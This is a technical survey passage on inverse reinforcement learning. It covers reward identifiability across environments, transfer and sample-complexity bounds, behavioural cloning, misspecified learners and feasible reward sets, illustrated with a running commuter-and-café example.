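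Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same rewards but different transition probabilities or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for this condition. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action a, where T¹_a and T²_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments, and stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The test succeeded in all 100 of the paper's random problems with 18 states and 5 actions.

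Some ambiguities remain however many demonstrators are observed. If part of the state evolves regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, then a bonus for every sunny day never changes behaviour, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. Missing the bonus does no harm wherever the weather remains beyond control. Rolland and colleagues therefore study a weaker requirement than identifying the true reward. They show that every reward that fits two environments gives an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing a demonstrator in the third would remove no further ambiguity. In a simulated grid with random wind, four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough to meet this requirement. The recovered reward differed from the true one but produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the demonstrators had faced.

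According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a learner who can choose suitable environments in which to watch the demonstrator can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant. The scale cannot be determined because their demonstrator is optimal and so makes no mistakes that would reveal it.

### Restricting the possible rewards

Stronger assumptions about the reward can replace a second environment. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator's preference between two actions depends only on the values of the states they lead to. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When actions have deterministic outcomes, Cao and colleagues show that one soft-optimal demonstrator identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states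 are linked. The assumption can also be tested against the data, since many policies fit no state-only reward.

A known deadline can serve the same purpose. As it approaches, future rewards have less influence on the demonstrator's choices, so the changes in her behaviour separate immediate rewards from later ones. This requires a reward that doesn't change over time, a known final reward, and enough variety in the states that her actions can reach.

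Knowing the reward's features also helps. Rolland and colleagues studied a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. With 400 states, their matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 that identification requires. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, two demonstrators were enough to determine all three weights exactly. This works only if the three features are the right ones.

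### Environments that barely differ

The rank test assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's exact policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the test can badly mislead a learner with finite data. Its example has two states, the second of which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and two environments where actions have almost no effect on the next state. Both demonstrators therefore act almost at random, and the opposite of the true reward fits their behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. The rank test still succeeds, because one action has a tiny effect in one of the environments.

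In a third environment, an agent in the rewarded state can choose to stay. With β = 1, a soft-optimal agent leaves that state 34% of the time under the true reward and 64% of the time under the learned reward.

To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the angle between their ambiguities. The reward changes that have no effect on behaviour in one environment form a flat subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. A change that neither demonstrator can reveal must lie in both subspaces. If these meet at a narrow angle, a large change can lie in one and remain close to the other, so that a little sampling noise hides it. Write ω for the smallest angle between them after setting aside the constants, which lie in both. If each demonstrator's behaviour is within ε̂ of soft-optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

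ε̂ / (c · sin²(ω/2))

where c depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. To reach ε̂ with K demonstrators, their algorithm needs on the order of K/ε̂² trajectories from each, up to logarithmic factors, so the loss falls as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. The theorem assumes soft-optimal demonstrators, bounded rewards, and that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in each state. The algorithm also needs to be able to run policies in each environment.

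The bound's weak point is its constant, which for ordinary soft-optimal demonstrators includes the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2R_max·H·β), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R_max = β = 1, these two factors multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the bound as a worst case, but part of the problem is real, because people's behaviour shows less about how bad an option is the more reliably they avoid it. On the rerouted roads, our commuter takes the detour about once in 400 days, so it would take years to measure the −6.

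With a single demonstrator, the bound has a second term that more data can't reduce. This term grows with the largest angle between the old environment's ambiguities and the new one's, so the guarantee covers only environments similar to the old one.

### Faster rates and their price

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), gives a learner a fixed list of environments and lets it choose where to observe the demonstrator next. The learner cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then keeps picking the one that would reveal most about the least certain parts of its estimate. They prove that the worst loss over the list falls as 1/N in the total number of trajectories N, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√N. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward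 the list can reveal, not on the length of the list.

The faster rate assumes a reward linear in known features and a soft-optimal demonstrator with known β, but it doesn't need every policy to visit every state. The proof builds on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), which measures errors in the weights by their effect on behaviour, so errors in directions that behaviour can't reveal count as zero. For a new environment that depends on such directions, Villin and colleagues have to add a bias term that no number of demonstrations on the list can remove. How long the first phase must last also depends on the unknown reward, so they gave it a third of the budget in their experiments.

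In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as taking turns did with 100. The learner often picked mazes with no route to any goal. Aimless wandering in such a maze shows that the demonstrator doesn't prefer any of the places she can reach.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) work with only one source environment and one target. They remove the ambiguity by assuming, for every state, the average reward of some reference behaviour. One such assumption would be that the road from the café is worth nothing. This fits the behaviour on the old roads, but it puts the trip to the café only 0.6 below the direct road instead of 6. After the rerouting, the assumption would wrongly send the commuter on the detour if the direct road had a toll of 3.

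If the assumption is right, the remaining error is sampling error. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities here, so it estimates them from recorded transitions in both environments. The regret bound falls only as the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound also requires the data to cover what the best target policy would do.

Hao and colleagues recommend solving for the source reward and the target values together, so that errors in fitting the reward don't carry directly into the values. In a sepsis treatment simulator with 2,500 source episodes, this cut the squared error in the target's action values from 5.41 to 3.17. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the better estimates hardly improved treatment.

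### If the aim is only to imitate

If the goal is only for a system to behave as the demonstrator does in the same environment, it doesn't matter which of the fitting rewards the learner finds. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy produces that same policy. When Villin and colleagues tested environments that all reveal the same information, methods that copied behaviour directly were competitive with methods that learned a reward.

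The objection fails when the environment changes, and handling such changes is the usual reason for learning a reward. The café learner could imitate the commuter perfectly until the city moved the road. Economists face the same problem when they predict the effect of a new policy. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect depends on why investors trade and not just on how they have traded.

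However, learning a reward does not guarantee better results than copying behaviour. Villin and colleagues trained several methods on 100 trajectories from a varied set of environments and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. Copying behaviour from a single environment gave a worst loss of 0.200. Learning a reward from a single environment was slightly worse, at 0.244, while learning one from actively chosen environments gave 0.126. The advantage over copying came from seeing the demonstrator in several environments.

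## How many demonstrations make the learned policy good

As long as the environment stays the same, the ambiguity of the reward need not harm the learned policy, but sampling error still can. The learner sees a finite number of trajectories and may mistake chance features of them for the demonstrator's usual behavior. Theorems can bound this error, although the first of them requires an impractically large amount of data.

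### From feature averages to value

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed for a policy that earns about as much reward as the demonstrator's, rather than trying to recover the reward itself. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the widest margin is small enough. The learner then picks one of the listed policies at random at the start of each trajectory, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations close to the demonstrator's.

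The learner doesn't know the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E, so it uses their average μ̂_E over m trajectories. Suppose that there are k features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The bound on m then takes three steps:

1. The discounted total of one feature lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, its average is off by more than η with probability at most 2 exp(−2(1 − γ)²η²m).
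2. The probability that at least one of the k averages is off by more than η is at most k times as large.
3. If every average is within η, then μ̂_E is within √k·η of μ_E in Euclidean distance. Value is w·μ and w has length at most 1, so the resulting error in value is also at most √k·η.

Abbeel and Ng allow ε/2 for this error and ε/2 for stopping the algorithm early, so η = ε/(2√k). Setting the failure probability in step 2 equal to δ and solving for m gives their theorem:

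m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 200,000 × 5.99, or about 1.2 million trajectories. An ε of 0.1 is 1% of the largest possible return of 10.

In practice, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than the theorem requires. On a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, Abbeel and Ng needed only a few trajectories to approach the demonstrator's performance, whereas the theorem requires about 10 million to come within 1% of the largest possible return. In a driving simulator, the method learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible.

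Part of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a demonstrator whose feature totals swing between their extremes from one trajectory to the next. In their 2026 paper on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this worst case with the actual variance. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and weights of length at most 1, a learner that matches feature averages as closely as it can falls short of the demonstrator by at most

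2 · [√(2v log(2/δ)/n) + 4B log(2/δ)/n]

after n trajectories. Here v is the sum of the variances of the feature totals, and B is the greatest length that the list of totals can have. Take ten totals that could each lie anywhere from 0 to 10 but have a standard deviation of only 0.5. About 22,000 trajectories then guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. That is still a lot, but it is about 54 times fewer than before.

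### The price of extra features

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is ε/3 if the learner makes no other errors. With 1,000 features and the other numbers as before, this is 1.9 million trajectories, compared with 212 million from Abbeel and Ng's formula. With 10 features it is 1.08 million, which is hardly a saving. Even that depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. A learner that doesn't know must enter each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, and add a feature that is always zero. With 21 features, the bound is 1.21 million.

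The improvement comes from a better third step, not from the new algorithm. By the earlier inequality for the feature gap, if every feature average is accurate to within η, so is the value, without the factor √k. Syed and Schapire believe that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same lower sample complexity. This is easy to check when some policy could produce the estimated averages exactly, the case Abbeel and Ng's published proof covers. The algorithm's error then adds at most ε/2, the sampling error adds at most another ε/2, and about 120,000 trajectories are enough in the ten-feature example.

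The new algorithm, which treats learning as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights, also needs fewer rounds. The number grows as log k instead of k log k, which matters when k is large because each round requires solving a planning problem. The guarantee is also one-sided. Abbeel and Ng's learner almost matches the demonstrator's performance, even when that performance is bad, while Syed and Schapire's can do much better if it is given the signs of the weights. Syed and Schapire tested both in a driving simulator with a demonstrator who drove slowly and hit other cars 2.23 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this exactly. The new method was given that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad, and it drove at medium speed without hitting anything.

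Both guarantees weaken if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. In Syed and Schapire's version, a difference of up to 0.01 in each state between the true reward and such a sum can increase the error by as much as 0.2 when γ = 0.9.

### A loss function for soft-optimal demonstrators

Many different policies can match the same feature averages. For soft-optimal demonstrators, the min-max form of IRL picks one by choosing the weights w that minimise

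L(w) = max_π [J_w(π) + H(π)/β] − w·μ̂_E

where J_w(π) is the value of π under the weights w, and H(π) is the expected entropy of a policy's choices, added up over the trajectory. The soft-optimal policy for w, written π_w, attains the maximum. In effect, the learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrator look least suboptimal. The loss is convex, so it has no false minima. Its slope is μ(π_w) − μ̂_E, which is zero when the soft-optimal policy reproduces the observed feature averages.

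For the commuter with β = 1, who took route A on k of n days, the loss is log(1 + e^θ) − θk/n. This is the negative of her average log-likelihood, so the estimate of θ is log(k/(n − k)), as in the first section. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that min-max IRL and maximum likelihood give the same answer when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, they agree only with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the two losses differ by how much better or worse, on average, the demonstrator's next states were than expected given her actions.

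Suppose the commuter cares only about finding a parking space, which is worth 5 to her. Route A leads to a space with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4, so A is worth 1 more on average and she takes it 73.1% of the time. Maximum likelihood uses only her choices of route. Min-max IRL matches the share of days on which she found a space, which depends mostly on luck, so it needs about 32 times as many days of data to estimate the value of a space equally well.

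The maximum likelihood loss may not be convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with a single observed trajectory, where the loss is 1.29 at one setting of the weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. A learner that starts on the higher-loss side of such a ridge and reduces the loss in small steps may never reach the other side. It is an open question whether any estimator for random transitions is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even for small finite problems.

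### Errors that fall as 1/n

A smooth convex loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. With n demonstrations, sampling noise shifts the location of the minimum by about 1/√n. The excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum value, grows with the square of that shift, so it should fall as 1/n. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n, with a quadratic dependence on the length of the task. To prove the faster rate, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had to show that the loss's curvature doesn't decrease too quickly away from the minimum.

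The theorem requires the reward to be linear in known features and the loss to curve upwards in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue λ of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the best weights w*, must therefore be positive, so any change in the weights would change behaviour. For the commuter's preference θ, λ is p(1 − p) = 0.197. If the learner used a separate weight for each route, raising both weights by the same amount would not change behaviour, and λ would be zero. The theorem still holds once the learner drops the direction that has no effect.

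The result is simplest to state for β = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*) ≤ 2.51 ε_n

KL(P_E‖P_ŵ) ≤ KL(P_E‖P_w*) + 1.59 ε_n

ε_n = 4D log(2/δ)/n + 32B² log²(2/δ)/(λn²)

P_E is the distribution of trajectories under the demonstrator's policy, and P_ŵ and P_w* are the distributions under the soft-optimal policies for ŵ and w*. D is an effective number of weights. It equals the actual number, d, when the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, and random transitions make it larger. In the parking example, D is about 32 although there is only one weight.

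The theorem also requires a minimum number of trajectories, roughly

n ≥ (log(2/δ)/λ) · max(20A²D, 13AB)

where A limits how far the demonstrator's choices can move a trajectory's feature totals from what the policy would lead one to expect. This ensures that the estimate lands in the region around w* where the curvature changes by at most a factor of e. There is also a version for every n, but its constants grow with the size of the allowed weights.

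For the commuter, A, B and D are all 1, so the minimum is about 380 days at δ = 0.05. After 10,000 days, the theorem bounds the error in θ by 0.14, about three times the usual large-sample figure of 0.044. If she preferred route A by 5 instead of 1, she would take route B less than 1% of the time, λ would be 0.0066, and the minimum would rise to about 11,000 days.

The squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so the error falls as 1/√n. The loss in value also falls as 1/√n, because the bound on it from KL divergence involves a square root. But the loss falls as 1/n if value includes entropy as well as reward, as in the soft-optimal demonstrator's objective. For the record of 69 days out of 100, the loss is then about 0.004 a day instead of 0.041.

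No method can beat the d/n rate for the squared weight error, even if the learner knows in advance that the true weights lie in some tiny region. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for β = 1 and large enough n, every estimator has a squared error of at least c·d/n with probability at least one half, for some true weights in that region. Their proof packs the region with at least 8^d candidates, so close together that no estimator can reliably distinguish them from n trajectories. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the model is correct and transitions are deterministic. But c is only about 0.00014, so the constants in the two bounds are far apart.

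If no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, more data can't reduce the first term of the KL bound, KL(P_E‖P_w*). Suppose the commuter takes route A on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones, half of all days are wet, and the learner's only feature is whether she took A. Its best prediction is a 70% chance of A every day, which leaves a KL divergence of about 0.10 per day. The theorem guarantees that the estimate of θ converges quickly to 0.85, the best available value, even though that value doesn't describe her preference in either kind of weather.

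Maximum likelihood has a weaker guarantee in this situation. Its bound also depends on the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the demonstrator to its probability under the best model. This ratio can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. However, the bound holds for any number of trajectories.

### When copying needs more data

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrator's choices, without inferring a reward. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the squared Hellinger distance for maximum-likelihood cloning also falls as 1/n. If the log-probabilities of actions are linear in d features, up to normalisation, the rate is d/n. IRL with d reward weights and deterministic transitions has the same rate, so inferring a reward has no general statistical advantage.

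IRL's advantage over cloning depends on whether the reward or the policy has the simpler description. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, the reward has 64 weights. A policy with separate probabilities for each of the 16,384 states and four actions has 49,152 free parameters, so the d/n rates suggest that cloning needs about 770 times as many trajectories. The rates don't strictly apply because the demonstrator was optimal rather than soft-optimal, but in the experiment, repeating the demonstrator's action in states already seen and acting at random elsewhere did take far more trajectories than IRL. Two simpler policies, which treated all the states in a 16 × 16 block alike, learned faster at first but never matched the demonstrator's performance.

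Cloning has the advantage over IRL when the behaviour is simple but no reward in the learner's class explains it. A driver who always follows the car in front is easy to copy, but an IRL learner whose reward features cover only speed and distance might never find a reward that explains her behaviour. Cloning also doesn't need a model of the environment, which IRL uses to plan.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that cloning is equivalent to min-max IRL with a particular reward, (1/β) log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the policy favours. Under this reward, the optimal value, including the entropy bonus, is zero in every state, so the equivalence holds exactly even when transitions are random. Cloning is therefore a form of IRL without assumptions about what the demonstrator is planning for.

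For cloning, the loss in value can fall faster than 1/√n. In Foster and colleagues' bound, the 1/√n term is proportional to the square root of a variance, which measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect her return. If she always takes the same action in a given state, this variance is zero and the remaining term falls as 1/n. Cloning can still do badly on long tasks, because a small mistake may lead to states the demonstrator never visited. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) showed that for some tasks with continuous actions, the error of methods like cloning grows exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. Feature matching avoids this if the true reward is in the learner's class, because the learner plans with knowledge of where its own actions lead.

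### Planning less far ahead

A learner with little data can sometimes do better by pretending that the demonstrator is short-sighted. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an optimal demonstrator with discount factor γ₀ and a learner that uses a smaller γ, both to infer the reward and to plan. With rewards between 0 and R and N observed pairs of states and actions, they bound the loss in value in the worst state by

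2R/(1 − γ)² · √(log(|S||Π_γ|/(2δ))/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where |Π_γ| is the number of different policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term comes from overfitting. It grows with γ because a longer horizon allows more policies to fit the data and gives errors more time to add up. The second term is the cost of planning with the wrong horizon, and it vanishes at γ = γ₀.

Suppose R = 1, γ₀ = 0.95, and the logarithm is about 20. With 25,000 observations, the bound is 16 at the true discount factor and 13.75 at γ = 0.92. With 100,000 observations, it is 8 at the true discount factor and 10.6 at γ = 0.92, so the shorter horizon no longer lowers the bound.

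The bound is a weak guarantee. The largest possible loss here is 20, and with the logarithm held fixed, the bound favours a shorter horizon only when even its lowest value is above 10. It is more useful for explaining why the trade-off exists than for predicting the size of the loss. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, along with the reward. In their tests on four tasks, a horizon shorter than the true one often gave better policies, especially when demonstrations were scarce.

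### A learner that cannot do what the demonstrator does

The results so far assume that the learner could behave like the demonstrator if it knew how. A robot with weaker joints can't, and neither can a self-driving car that fails to recognise hand signals. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study what a learner can achieve when the demonstrator's policy lies outside Π, the finite set of policies available to the learner, in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*.

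If the learner knows the transition probabilities, a tournament between the available policies gives a guarantee. It compares them in pairs and looks for the one whose visits to states and actions most resemble the demonstrations. With rewards between 0 and 1, the chosen policy's value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

3Δ/(1 − γ) + a term that falls as √(log(|Π|/δ)/N)/(1 − γ)

up to logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of observed states and actions, and Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the demonstrator's visit frequencies and those of the closest available policy. If Δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.6 out of a largest possible return of 10, and no amount of data reduces it. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The computation is the obstacle, since a million policies form about 500 billion pairs.

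Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues about tasks with H steps, two actions and on the order of 2^H states. Any algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to the number of policies to find one within 1/4 of optimal. The number of policies can be as large as 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 steps. This holds even if the learner can ask for the demonstrator's action values in any state.

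An efficient algorithm therefore needs some further assumption about the task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let the learner practise from states that the demonstrator visited, so that it doesn't have to find them by exploring. They then measure how much the limits on its policies matter. At each of these states, they compare the best improvement that any action could bring with the best that an available policy could bring. The average difference, for the worst reward and current policy, is ε_Π. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss is at most

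Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log|𝓡|/n)

where ε is the error in planning, |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards, and n is the number of rounds of training. More computation can reduce the last two terms but not the first. With 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, an ε_Π of 0.05 costs at most 5 out of a possible 100. An ε_Π of 1 makes the bound as large as the whole possible return, so the guarantee is useful only if the available policies can nearly match the best action in most of the states where the demonstrator goes.

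Practising from the demonstrator's states can also waste effort. If the commuter takes an alley too narrow for the learner's van, practising from the far end of the alley is useless. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states from a weaker driver helps if there are enough data from that driver and they cover the states the best available policy would visit. Recordings of a mediocre driver in the same van may therefore help more than further recordings of the commuter.

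## How many observations pin down the reward

A wrong reward can still produce a good policy, so the sample sizes in the last section don't bound the error in the reward itself. If the demonstrator is optimal, more data can at best determine the feasible reward set, which is the set of all rewards under which her behaviour is optimal.

### The set as a list of inequalities

Suppose a commuter leaves home by one of two roads. The direct road to work is worth x to her. The other road is worth y and passes a café, which is open with probability q. If it is open she stops there, which is worth z, and otherwise she drives on to work. All three rewards lie between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. The only states that matter are home and the café. She always takes the direct road, so if she is optimal,

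x ≥ y + qz

and the feasible set consists of all the triples (x, y, z) that satisfy this. With q = 0.5, the rewards (0.5, 0.25, 0.4) belong to it and (0.5, 0.25, 1) don't.

In a larger problem there is one such inequality for every action that the demonstrator avoids, in every state and at every time step. Metelli and colleagues work with an equivalent formula. A reward function r is feasible if and only if there are numbers V and G, with G never negative, such that

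r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ T_h(s′ | s, a)V_{h+1}(s′) − G_h(s, a) · 1[she never takes a in s at step h]

Here h counts the time steps, V is the value of each state under her policy, and G is what she would lose by taking action a once. In the example, V is x at home and z at the café, and G for the detour is x − y − qz. The formula for soft-optimal demonstrators has (1/β) log π where this one has −G. An optimal demonstrator's choices show only that G is not negative.

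The learner therefore has to estimate which actions she ever takes, but not how often, and where every action leads. If the learner already knows which actions she takes, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Here ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the summed absolute errors in the next-state probabilities times the number of steps left. With ten steps left and a total error of 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.18. On the commute, an estimate of q = 0.6 instead of 0.5 moves the set by 0.0625. For example, the rewards (1, 0.5, 1) fit the true q, and the nearest ones that fit the estimate are (1, 0.4375, 0.9375).

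### The least that any method needs

In Metelli and colleagues' setting, the learner makes an observation by naming a state, an action and a time step. It then receives one random next state and the action that the demonstrator takes in the state it named. Write S for the number of states, A for the number of actions and H for the number of steps. They prove that for every method that gets within ε of the feasible set with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a problem on which the expected number of observations is at least of the order of

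H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

For H = 10, S = 20, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 8 million times 23, or about 184 million, leaving out the theorem's small constants. The theorem also requires H to be at least 12 and δ to be at most 1/32. With H = 12 and δ = 0.03, the expression gives 325 million, but with the constants included, the theorem guarantees a minimum of only about 78,000.

The factors have different origins:

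- HSA is the number of combinations of step, state and action, each of which can have its own next-state probabilities. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its observations, and one factor of H disappears.
- H²/ε² comes from the accuracy that each combination needs. A small error in a transition probability can change an action's value by up to about H times as much, because up to H rewards may follow. The learner needs the probabilities to within about ε/H, and sampling error falls only as one over the square root of the number of observations.
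- log(1/δ) comes from a search for one unusual action. In the proof, every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that makes the good state slightly more likely. The demonstrator takes a different action. Her choice has to be optimal even against the unusual one, so the feasible rewards depend on which action that is.
- The S in the brackets comes from a second construction, in which an action can lead to any of about S states. Half of these are slightly more likely than average and half slightly less. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, so finding the right one takes about S times as much information as answering a single yes-or-no question.

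The extra S is needed because the Hausdorff distance covers the worst reward function in the set, which can be high where the learner overestimates the next-state probabilities and low where it underestimates them. For one reward function fixed in advance, the errors in these probabilities would partly cancel, and the extra S would not be needed.

These observations are almost entirely about the environment, because the proof assumes the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy. If the learner instead knew the transition probabilities, and the demonstrator always took the same action in a given state and step, then 240 observations would determine the set exactly, one for each of the 20 states at each of the 12 steps.

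### A method that matches the bound

The matching method is simple. It draws one observation from every combination of step, state and action, and repeats this until its confidence bounds are all tight enough. Metelli and colleagues prove that it stops after at most

8H³SA/ε² · (log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C)

observations, where C is another logarithm. Apart from logarithms, this is the same order as the lower bound, so a cleverer choice of queries can't improve the growth rate. The constants are another matter. In the example with H = 12, the upper bound is about 28 billion, roughly 360,000 times the guaranteed minimum. We know how the requirement grows, but not how large it is.

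The method also needs access to any state at any time. A simulator can provide this, but a learner on a real commute can't start at any junction at any moment. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023), the learner starts each trip at the beginning and finds out what the demonstrator would do in each state it reaches. The number of trips needed is of order H⁴S²A/ε², up to logarithms. The error measure is weaker, since it averages over the states that a policy visits, but accuracy can't be required in states that no policy can reach. The theorem applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 7 × 10⁻²² in the running example, so the result describes a limiting rate and gives no usable sample size.

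### Fixed recordings

Most learners have recordings and can't ask for more. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *Offline Inverse RL* that the feasible set can then be impossible to learn. If the commuter always takes the direct road, her recordings contain no information about q. Suppose q is either 0 or 1. The feasible set is x ≥ y in one case and x ≥ y + z in the other, and these sets are 0.5 apart. Since the recordings look the same in both cases, no estimate can guarantee an error below 0.25, even with unlimited data. The general proof also compares two environments that differ only in the results of an action missing from the data.

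Lazzati and colleagues had already made the feasible set easier to estimate by weakening its definition. The older definition requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, so the learner has to know what she would do even in states she never visits. Theirs requires only that no other policy has a higher expected return from the initial state. The learner can then ignore her behaviour in states she never visits, but it still has to know where the actions she avoids would have led.

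As a replacement, they propose two sets that the learner can estimate. The inner set contains the rewards that fit whatever the missing transitions are, and the outer set contains the rewards that fit for at least one possibility. On the commute these are

x ≥ y + max(0, z) and x ≥ y + min(0, z)

The rewards (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) are certainly feasible because they are in both sets, and (0.5, 0.9, −0.1) are certainly infeasible because they are in neither. The rewards (0.5, 0.25, 1) are only in the outer set, so their feasibility depends on whether q is above 0.25. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable set approximates the true one more tightly from inside or outside.

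If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the number of her trajectories needed does not depend on ε. Every state she visits only has to appear in them at least once. The transition probabilities come from a second dataset, which can record anyone's behaviour as long as it includes her actions. Its required size grows as 1/ε².

Sampling error could still put a wrong reward into the estimated inner set. A second algorithm guards against this by considering all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. It adds a reward to the inner set only if the reward passes for all of them, and removes one from the outer set only if it fails for all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates. Lazzati and colleagues call this property "inclusion monotonicity", but it describes how the sets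 are nested at one sample size, not improvement as data accumulate. The guarantee adds a term to the required sample size that grows as H⁶. An engineer can use the result to check a reward function from any other source, and they tried this on recordings of motorway driving.

With recordings of the demonstrator alone, every reward in the inner set gives her action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. The set therefore can't represent someone who gives up a small pleasure now to avoid something worse later. Suppose the café is always open, the road to it is scenic and the café is awful, so that her true rewards are (0, 0.8, −1). She is right to drive direct, since the detour is worth −0.2 in total, but the inner set excludes these rewards because y is larger than x. Inferring such motives requires data on where the avoided action leads, such as recordings of other drivers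 who took the detour.

### Deliberately low estimates

Zhao and colleagues deal with missing data by lowering the estimated rewards. They insert the estimated transition probabilities into the formula with V and G, then subtract a penalty that is large for states and actions with little data. With high probability, the estimate r̂ is then nowhere above the true reward r that has the same V and G.

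Low estimates are safer because a planner seeks out whatever looks best, including any overestimate. Suppose that r̂ ≤ r everywhere, that π is optimal under r, and that the two rewards give π values within ε of each other. If π̂ is within ε′ of optimal under r̂, then

J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π) − ε′ ≥ J_r(π) − ε − ε′

so planning with the estimate costs at most ε + ε′. The estimate has to be accurate only along the path of one good policy. Everywhere else it just has to be low enough.

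The number of trajectories needed is of order H⁴S²C/ε², where C measures how well the data cover that good policy. If the policy does something that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If the recordings come from the demonstrator and the guarantee concerns her own policy, C is 1, and for rewards no larger than 1 the order falls to H³S²/ε². Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H²SC·min(S, A)/ε², which leaves a gap whenever states outnumber actions, as they usually do. They conclude that, in this setting, inferring rewards is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning from recordings.

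Lazzati and colleagues object that when the data cover only part of the environment, this method doesn't recover its target exactly, even with unlimited data. They add that one can always find a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal, such as 0 for her actions and −1 for all others. That is true, but a planner using such a reward would only copy her.

### Too many states to check

All these sample sizes grow with the number of states, which makes them impractical when the state is a camera image or a continuous road position. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a modest number of known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that even under this assumption, the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set still grows with the number of states.

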